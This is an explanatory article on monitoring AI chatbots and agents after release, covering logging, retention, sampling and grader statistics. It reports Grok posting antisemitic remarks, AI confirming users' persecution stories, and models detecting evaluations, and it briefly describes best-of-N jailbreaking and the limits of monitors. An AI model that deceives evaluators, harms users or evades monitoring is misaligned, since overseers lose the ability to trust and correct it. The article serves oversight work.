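# Monitoring and testing interactive AI systems after release

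## Why live AI conversations cannot be checked in advance

Post-deployment monitoring means watching and testing an AI system while people use it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, applies the term to any measurement of a system already in use. Monitoring matters most for interactive systems, which include chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants, game characters that talk with players, and AI agents that carry out tasks by operating software. Their output is live-generated, meaning that a model composes the text, speech, image or action during use, so nobody can review it before it reaches the user.

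Older interactive products can be checked in full before release. A person writes every line of a bank's phone menu or a game character's dialogue, and other people can read it all before the public does. The caller or player chooses a path, but every path uses approved text, and a patient tester can try them all.

Before a game goes on sale on Steam, the PC game store run by Valve, its developer fills in a *Content Survey* that separates AI content made during development from content the game generates while it runs. Valve's reviewers examine art or text made during development as they would any other. They have no finished output to examine when content is generated live, so the developer must instead describe the guardrails that keep the AI from producing anything illegal. Valve rejects live-generated adult-only sexual content even if the developer describes such guardrails.

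In *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), Epic Games introduced a tool for people who build their own game worlds inside the online game Fortnite. Instead of writing a tree of dialogue, the creator briefly describes how a character thinks, what it knows and how it behaves, and a model composes the lines. Epic opened the tool for public releases on 30 July 2026, as it had announced in *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). Its rules forbid some kinds of character, including romantic partners and characters designed to give medical guidance. Epic can check a description against those rules in advance, but it can't check the lines because the model composes them during the conversation.

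In May 2025, Epic put an AI version of Darth Vader into Fortnite, speaking in the voice of the actor James Earl Jones. When a player swore at the character, it swore back, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. The curse wasn't in a script, so reviewers could not have removed it beforehand. Epic said it pushed a fix within 30 minutes, in a statement carried by GamesRadar+ in *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*.

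### How a model composes a reply

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model takes in all the text so far (its instructions, the conversation, and whatever it has already written of the reply) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token by chance, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

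$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a customer asks how many days a refund will take, and the model gives "three" a probability of 0.6 and "five" a probability of 0.3. About three in ten customers who ask this will read "five". The model then continues from a text in which the refund takes five days, so the rest of the conversation depends on which word it picked.

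The number of possible replies grows very fast with length. If a model has only two plausible tokens at each of 50 steps, enough for a few sentences, it can produce $2^{50}$ replies, or about $10^{15}$. A reviewer reading one per second would need about 36 million years to read them all. Many of those replies would mean the same thing, so the count overstates the real variety, but a reviewer can't tell which ones differ in a way that matters without reading them. The count also covers only the first reply, and each later one depends on what the user says in between, which could be anything.

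Even with random sampling turned off, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how freely the software picks among the less probable tokens. At zero it always takes the most probable one, so in theory the same prompt should get the same reply every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, reports a 2025 test that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common came up only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

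The same prompt can produce different responses because of other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the result. For example, adding $10^{20}$ to 0.1 and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The discrepancies inside a model are much smaller, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), by the developers of the SGLang serving software, gives the same explanation.

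Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 replies then came out identical. The change slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. Identical replies help engineers reproduce faults, but they do little for advance review, because a user who words a question slightly differently has sent a new prompt, and nobody can list all the possible prompts.

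### The model is one part of the product

Users talk to a system, and the model is one component of it. A customer-service assistant typically also has a system prompt (standing instructions the customer doesn't see), documents it looks up, tools such as a refund function, filters that block some inputs and outputs, and the conversation history. The same distinction appears in recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act (available in *AI Act Documents* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website), under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

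A change in any component can change how the system behaves. In the first version of Fortnite's AI characters, Google's Gemini model processed the player's speech and wrote the reply, ElevenLabs' software turned the reply into a voice, Epic Games added safety layers, and game code could rewrite the character's instructions during play. Epic's later documentation describes models that it hosts itself. A character's replies could therefore have come from a different model even if its creator had changed nothing.

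The best-documented case is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic. In the spring of 2026 users complained that it had got worse. The explanation came in April, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Programmers who reached the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface had seen no decline. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

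- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning, once, from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
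- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt capping text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100 unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and the line came out on 20 April.

Anthropic had tested all of this beforehand. The bug got past human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and the staff's own daily use, and weeks of internal testing showed no measured loss from the prompt line. Testing missed these problems partly because many employees used a different build from the public one. The bug also appeared only in stale sessions, which a test suite can easily leave out.

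Other failures of this type do more damage than bad code. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction, mistakenly included in the system prompt, that led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company dated the fault to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). If xAI's own account is right, testing the underlying model alone would not have caught the problem.

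### Rare failures at scale

Testing before release is worthwhile and catches many faults, but it is limited mainly by the number of replies a live service sends. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At one reply per message, a fault that occurs in one reply out of 100,000 would appear 25,000 times a day.

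A test before release can easily miss a rare fault. If each reply fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ replies is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 1/100{,}000$, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of containing a failure. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once, a tester would need roughly 300,000 replies, and would also have to recognise the fault when it appeared.

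Real failures are less evenly spread. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gave each query $x_i$ its own probability $p_i$ of drawing out the bad behaviour, which makes the chance of at least one failure

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Many queries that look harmless have a small but nonzero probability $p_i$. Even a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards) that the model nearly always refuses may succeed if someone sends it often enough. Much of the total risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them.

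Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from those missing queries. They measure $p_i$ for each test query and convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls almost linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to the number of queries expected after release. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and a developer does not yet have the questions users will ask next month. The forecast also varies with the test set because the line is fitted to only ten points.

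Another approach is to search for examples of the fault directly. The simplest way is to generate replies and keep those that show the fault, but if the fault occurs once in 100,000 replies, finding each example takes about 100,000 replies. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for building a generator that produces realistic examples more efficiently. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline that collects true examples by generating and filtering replies, then trains the model further on them.

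Tests lack the volume of real use. Rao and colleagues point out that controlled tests also leave out the variety of real interactions, and that some models have been able to detect when they are being evaluated.

### A cycle, and two ways to be wrong

So much of the checking has to happen after release, in a cycle. The company records conversations and examines a sample of them. It measures how often a given failure occurs, intervenes where harm is under way, corrects the cause, and tests the corrected system before releasing it more widely. It then keeps recording, because the correction may have broken something else.

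In the Claude Code episode, this loop ran slowly. Reports began in early March, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from ordinary complaints, partly because each change affected different users on a different schedule. The investigation moved forward when users sent in specific, reproducible examples. Once engineers had a suspected cause, they could remove lines from the system prompt, see what each one did, and revert the harmful change. Anthropic then promised to test every system prompt change more broadly and to gradually release any change that might make the agent less capable.

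Measuring requires a monitor, either a person or a program, to tell bad replies from good ones. Any monitor makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a safe reply that it flags, and a missed detection is an unsafe reply that it doesn't flag. The false alarm rate is the share of safe replies flagged, and the missed detection rate is the share of unsafe replies not flagged.

Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% and a missed detection rate of 10%, and it checks the ten million daily replies described earlier, 100 of which are bad. It catches 90 of the bad replies but also flags about 100,000 good ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. A stricter standard for raising the alarm would reduce the false alarms but miss more bad replies. The two errors also affect different people. If the system acts on a false alarm, it may refuse an honest customer, while a missed detection affects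 whoever the bad reply harms.

### Who watches, and what each can see

The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers users a product built on it. One company may do both, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. When the roles are separate, the developer can examine the model's internal workings and training, but often doesn't know what the model is being used for unless the deployer monitors its use and shares that information. Rao and colleagues draw this point from an earlier study of transparency among model developers. The deployer knows its own instructions, documents and customers, but usually can't examine the model's internal workings.

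Even a deployer may choose to see few of the conversations. Epic Games does not store what players and AI characters say unless a player reports a character, in which case Epic receives a text log. This protects players, many of whom are children, but it limits the record to conversations that someone disliked enough to report. A character that told a player something false but pleasant would probably never appear in that record.

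Like Valve's reviewers, regulators and other overseers often work from a company's description of its safeguards, along with complaints and incident reports. Outside testers can question the public product as any user can, but they don't see other people's conversations.

Customers sometimes have good evidence of their own that a system has changed. InfoQ (2026) reported that during the problems with Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo, who does not work for Anthropic, published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching before it acted towards editing straight away. These symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later account, although it did not confirm every claim in the audit. The session files could show that behaviour had changed, but finding the reasoning-clearing bug required access to Anthropic's own code, and even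 with that access its engineers needed more than a week.

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on providers of models and providers of systems, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that definitions of "model" remain sparse and often depend on the definition of "system". When a fault involves both the model and the system, such as a provider's safety filter failing to handle a deployer's instructions, it may be unclear who was responsible for catching it.

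## What is logged, how long it is kept and who may read it

Engineers need a record of what each part of a system did so they can find out which part caused a bad reply. A log is the stored record of events, and a trace links all the events behind one reply. The trace for a chatbot that only talks may hold little more than the question, the answer and the model's name, but an assistant that looks things up and spends money needs a much longer trace.

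### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI assistant that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. The assistant finds the order, refunds €64 and promises the money within three days. The shop's policy says five, and on the fourth day the customer complains. A full trace of this invented case would look like this:

| Time | What the trace records | What nobody can establish without it |
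|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | The customer's message and a conversation number | Whether the customer wanted a refund or a new lamp |
| 14:02:11 | The score from a classifier (a model that rates text for a kind of harm) | Whether the safety filter ran, and how close it came to blocking the message |
| 14:02:12 | The search for the refund policy, with the document found and its version | Whether the assistant saw the five-day rule or an old page |
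| 14:02:13 | The model call, with the exact model, the system prompt version and the temperature | Whether the error began with a new model or new instructions |
| 14:02:14 | The order lookup, with the number sent and the data returned | Whether €64 is what this customer paid |
| 14:02:16 | The model's request for a €64 refund | Whether the model or the payment software chose the sum |
| 14:02:39 | The customer's click on "confirm" and the sum on the screen | Whether the customer agreed, and to what |
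| 14:02:40 | The payment system's answer | Whether any money moved |
| 14:02:43 | The final reply and its classifier score | What the shop promised |

With this trace, an engineer can tell apart two faults that look the same to the customer. If the policy document gave five days and the model wrote three, the model made the mistake. If the search returned last year's policy, which gave three, the model copied it correctly and the shop needs to delete the old page. An engineer who had only the question and the answer might rewrite the system prompt and leave the old page in place. Timestamps can also show that the approval step did nothing, for example if the refund went out before the customer clicked "confirm".

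A full trace gives engineers the inputs they need to rerun the same step and see how often the error returns, but it doesn't show why the model produced one word rather than another.

### A common format

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines standard names for most of these fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives different companies' programs a shared format for recording what they do. Its basic unit is the span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Handling the refund would produce several linked spans: one for each model call, one for the document search, and one for each use of a tool.

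A model-call span must record the operation and the provider. It should also record the temperature and other generation settings, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped. Separate fields record the model requested and the model that responded. These can differ because a program can request a general name such as "gpt-4" and get a response from a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". If the developer points the general name at a newer version, the second field will show the new version.

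Graders and classifiers can add their results to the log too. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a record that contains the name of the test, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and a written explanation, and is linked to the reply that was tested. OpenTelemetry only carries the result, which another program has to produce.

By default the conventions leave out the user's messages, the system prompt, the replies, the retrieved documents and the details of tool calls, because these are often sensitive and take up a lot of space. With these settings, the shop's trace would show that the assistant ran a refund tool at 14:02:40, but not how much it refunded or what it told the customer.

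OpenTelemetry describes two ways to store conversation text. A developer can put it directly in the spans, which suits a test environment with little traffic. For a live service with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span. An engineer investigating slow replies can then use the traces without needing permission to read anyone's conversation.

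The format is still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. Wang also notes that a trace covers only the steps somebody has set up to record. If the shop records traffic only at the gateway between its software and the model, it will miss any search or tool call that doesn't pass through the gateway.

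### Records of decisions, and how to detect tampering

A trace covers one reply, but an investigator may also need to know who approved the model and who changed the prompt. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording these decisions in the same ledger as the technical events.

The main example is an imaginary bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after release, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended an unsuitable loan. The bank needs to know which version of the model was live that day, which prompt and settings it used, which customers could reach it, and who had approved that. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and emails. In the proposed ledger, programs write an entry whenever they train, test, release or reconfigure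 a model, and managers write one when they approve a release or waive a rule. Every entry has a time, an author and the identifiers of the model and deployment, so the bank can retrieve all the entries about the chatbot in chronological order.

Each entry also contains a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the text. Changing even one character gives a different fingerprint. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, its hash is

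$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the entry before. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose an employee changes an old entry to make a release look approved. A checking program goes through the ledger from the start and recomputes every hash. The result for the altered entry doesn't match the stored hash, and the program reports the entry's position. If the employee replaces that hash as well, the next entry stops matching, because its own hash depended on the old one.

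In the basic chain, anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every later hash, so the altered ledger will pass the check. Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that passes too. The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the employee can't change it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures and outside timestamping services for stronger protection. Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

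The developer and the deployer may not want to show each other their logs. Under the proposal, a developer can publish a signed reference to an entry in its own ledger, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash of the model file. A deployer, such as a bank, can then check that it is running the model the developer tested, without seeing the training data. The researchers built a small working version in Python but left trials with real auditors to later research.

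Nobody may alter the ledger, so the Python version stores a hash of each request and reply there and keeps the text elsewhere, if at all. The company can then keep a promise to delete conversations without breaking the chain. However, a hash gives weak privacy for a short, predictable message, because an outsider can hash likely messages until one matches.

### How long consumer chats last

People tell chatbots about illnesses and debts, and employees paste in passwords and unreleased code. Every copy of those conversations can leak, so companies limit how long they keep the text and who can open it. These limits also restrict what anyone can investigate later.

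In its consumer products, Anthropic removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its own storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If the user lets Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep a copy for up to five years with identifying details removed. Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training.

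When an automated classifier flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. In the last five of those years, the company could know that the classifier once flagged a user but have no way to check whether it was right.

Opting out of training may not cover chats flagged for safety review. Anthropic promises on the same help page that it will not use a person's chats for future training once they turn the setting off. But ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's privacy policy makes an exception for flagged chats.

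According to OpenAI's help pages in 2025, ChatGPT users could also opt out of training or use temporary chats, which the company deleted after 30 days. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Hub* that year listed a default retention period of 18 months for Gemini app chats, which users could change to 3 or 36 months. Google could keep chats that a human reviewer had seen for up to three years, separated from the user's account. It kept temporary chats for 72 hours.

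A 72-hour limit is long enough to catch an attack in progress, but if someone complains a week later about bad advice in a temporary chat, the company will have no copy. With a 30-day limit, a company can examine most complaints about recent conversations. It can't apply a new test to conversations from months earlier, so it has to decide which figures to calculate before the text is deleted.

### Business terms and zero retention

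Businesses that use a model through a programming interface (an API) usually have separate terms. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, replies and classifier results from API traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google's terms for the Gemini API in 2025 set a retention period of 55 days.

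Businesses that need more privacy can use a zero data retention contract, under which the developer processes a request and then discards the text. OpenAI offers this to customers it approves, along with a weaker version called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep the customer's text out of the abuse logs, but the weaker version still allows product features to save conversations. Even under zero data retention, some features, such as stored files and hosted agents, save data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps any image its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review it.

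Under zero retention, the developer can still check each message as it arrives, but it can't compare a request with earlier ones. The deployer can still keep its own logs, so the shop in the refund example could still have its full trace.

Attackers can exploit a filter that keeps no record of past requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. A reviewer with the whole record would see 300 versions of the same question from one account, while the filter would assess each version as if it were the first. A developer could still count an account's flagged requests without keeping their text, but the count would miss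 an attacker whose individual requests look harmless, such as someone who splits a hacking job into ordinary programming questions.

For this reason Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a standard option on its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026 it has required 30 days' retention for the Mythos class of models, which includes the widely available Claude Fable 5 and its successors, even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said it expected this to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

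By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company keeps under this rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for a reason such as an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Reviewers need access because most alarms for rare harms are false, and somebody has to read the text to find out which are real.

### Keeping the logs on the customer's side

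Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept the 30-day rule, and both companies have since developed a compromise. Under it, the customer holds the text, while automated systems look for patterns across many requests.

OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure or are stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. When the system detects misuse, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a penalty.

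OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for a particular customer's use of a model by giving written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. It may instead keep the conversations that its classifiers flag and have people review them, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Anthropic's version is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen login details. The flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable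 models with zero retention for their internal business applications, although the filters that act during a conversation still apply.

These systems restore some of the monitoring that zero retention rules out, but they make it harder to check an alarm. OpenAI may have to decide whether to restrict a customer knowing only a category and a severity level, without the text that would show whether the alarm was false. Anthropic's design relies on the customer to investigate, which works well if someone has stolen an employee's password but badly if the customer's management is behind the misuse. If an attacker used credentials stolen from several companies, the evidence would also be split across those companies' storage.

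### Studying conversations in bulk

Many questions don't require anyone to read a particular person's chat. A developer may want to know how many people ask for medical advice, or whether a new kind of scam has appeared. Anthropic built a system for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described in *Clio*. A language model reads the conversations, and employees see only descriptions of large groups of them. It works in four steps:

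1. The model summarises each conversation in terms of a few attributes, such as the user's request, with an instruction to leave out private details. Software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. The model reads a selection of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description for the whole group.
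4. The system drops any cluster with too few users or conversations. The model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes those that could identify someone.

To measure accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics and ran them through the system. It recovered the right topics 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations shift between topics and are probably harder to sort. To test privacy, the researchers had a model look for personal details at each step, and it found almost none in the final descriptions. This is limited evidence, because a model that misses a private detail when writing a summary may also miss it when auditing one.

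Clio helped Anthropic find misuse that was not apparent from any single conversation. One cluster showed a coordinated operation in which many accounts used similar prompts to produce spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. The researchers also compared Clio's clusters with the flags from Anthropic's existing classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who shared their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed combat, and they had missed some harmful requests presented as translation.

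Later work used the same tool to study how people use AI. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers found that about 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship. These studies depend on retained text, and the original study excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements.

Clio's privacy rests on several filters, none of which comes with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does give one. It requires that adding or removing one record barely changes what the system is likely to publish. If $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of records that differ in one record, and $M$ is the analysis, then for any set of possible results $S$

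$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. A record can be one conversation or everything one user wrote. The second option protects people better because a user may mention the same illness in 20 chats.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, built a system of this type in *Urania*. It adds random noise when it forms the clusters and picks keywords for each one. A language model then writes each description from the keywords alone, so it can't repeat a sentence from somebody's chat. Stronger privacy requires more noise, so the results lose detail, especially about smaller topics.

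### Whether aggregation hides rare harms

Both methods drop small groups to protect the people in them, which may also remove dangerous conversations if they are rare. If a fault occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, a study of a million conversations would contain about ten cases. If the system hides any cluster with fewer than 100, the fault will not appear in the results.

Differential privacy makes a similar cut. A standard method adds noise to the size of each group and publishes the group only if the noisy count exceeds

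$$1 + \frac{\ln(1/2\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the threshold is about 14. A group of ten would exceed it less than 1% of the time, while a group of 100 would almost always appear.

A study of 100 million conversations would contain about 1,000 cases of the same fault, but the larger number helps only if the clustering groups those cases together, which it might not. Ten people who receive the same dangerous medical advice may have asked about ten different illnesses, and the system would then file each conversation under its illness. An analyst can reduce this problem by grouping conversations by the type of error in the reply, but then has to know in advance which error to look for.

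Bulk analysis is best at finding common patterns and coordinated campaigns, including ones nobody thought to look for. To find a harm that affects ten people in a million, a company needs to search the conversations themselves, which it can do only while it still has them.

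## Sampling conversations and estimating how often things go wrong

Even a company that keeps all its conversations can read only a small fraction of them. It uses that fraction to estimate prevalence, the share of all turns, conversations or users affected by a given failure. These shares can differ a lot. Suppose 1,000 people each hold ten conversations with a chatbot, each conversation contains ten replies, and one of the 100,000 replies is dangerous. The failure then affects 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations and 0.001% of replies, so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret without its unit.

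Much of the published method for estimating prevalence comes from social networks, which have done it for years. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, Facebook and Instagram count views rather than posts because some posts reach far more people than others. Reviewers label a sample of views, and the estimate is the share that showed forbidden content.

### Four ways to choose what to read

| How the company chooses | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
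|---|---|---|
| Uniform random: every conversation has the same chance | The rate of any failure a reader can recognise, including ones nobody expected | The rate of a very rare failure, unless the sample is huge |
| Stratified: it divides traffic into groups, samples each at a different rate and weights the results | The overall rate, with less reading, and the rate in each group | Rare failures in a group it samples thinly |
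| Classifier-flagged: it reads only what a classifier picked out | The share of flags that are real | How many failures the classifier missed, and so the overall rate |
| User complaints | Which faults users notice and mind | The rate of any failure |

Complaints are easy to collect and often specific, and in the Claude Code episode they gave Anthropic the reproducible examples it needed. But people don't complain about replies they like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's moral judgments and personal decisions. In some, the AI had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that searched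 only its thumbs-down ratings would tend to miss these conversations.

Pinterest engineers found a similar gap on the company's image-sharing service. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

A different problem with counting classifier flags is that the count goes up when engineers lower the score needed for a flag, even if the conversations haven't changed.

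A uniform random sample avoids both problems, at least for the conversations the company can see. It leaves out conversations that are covered by zero-retention contracts or that users have already deleted, and these may differ from the rest.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read $n$ randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the reviewers find the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

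$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 clean conversations. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers need about 300,000 clean conversations. Reading them at a minute each would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work. If reviewers find a single failure, they need about 474,000 conversations to support the same claim.

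Meta has this problem with its rarest violations, so it publishes only an upper limit for them, such as "no more than 4 in 10,000 views", and warns that small changes in that limit between reports may mean nothing.

The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. If 300,000 conversations come from 3,000 heavy users, they contain much less information than the same number from 300,000 people, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. The rule further assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read, which is hard for someone reading a thousand conversations a week.

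### When the reader is a machine

To read at this scale, companies use graders, which are language models with written instructions for labelling recorded conversations. At Pinterest, labelling with a grader cost less than a tenth as much as human review. But like any other monitor, a grader raises false alarms and misses some failures.

A grader's sensitivity is 100% minus its missed detection rate, and its specificity is 100% minus its false alarm rate. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity checks a million conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are bad. It flags 900 of the bad conversations and 4,995 (0.5%) of the 999,000 safe ones. That makes 5,895 flagged conversations, or 0.59% of the total, and only about 15% of those flags are correct. A company that reported the flagged share as its failure rate would overstate the problem almost sixfold.

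If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards. With true rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the flagged rate is $r = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.005895 + 0.995 - 1}{0.90 + 0.995 - 1} = 0.001$$

which recovers the true 0.1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders.

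When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the company assumes a specificity of 99.6% when it is really 99.5%, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.21%, double the true rate. If it assumes 99.4%, the formula gives a negative rate.

Lee and colleagues show how this uncertainty carries through. Suppose the grader labels $n$ conversations, and people have separately labelled $m_0$ safe and $m_1$ bad conversations to measure its errors. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

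$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat\pi)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \hat\pi^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

The first term shrinks as the grader labels more conversations, which costs little. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the last term is tiny because it contains the square of 0.001. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the middle term, which depends on how many safe conversations people have labelled. For common failures, a modest number of human labels can be enough. In one of the paper's examples, where the grader labels 30% of replies positive, about 200 human labels produce an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

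For the rare failure above, people would have to label about 19,000 safe conversations to measure specificity to within 0.1 of a percentage point. Even then, the corrected rate could lie anywhere from zero to about 0.21%. The company would do better to skip the grader and have people label a random sample of 19,000 conversations. It would expect to find about 19 failures, which would put the rate between roughly 0.06% and 0.16%.

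*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, $s + c - 1$, is small. For a grader with 20% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the denominator is 0.15, so the formula multiplies any error in the numerator by nearly seven.

Pinterest mostly avoids the correction by reducing false alarms first. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune the grader's instructions to lower that rate while keeping sensitivity acceptable, and apply the correction only if the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

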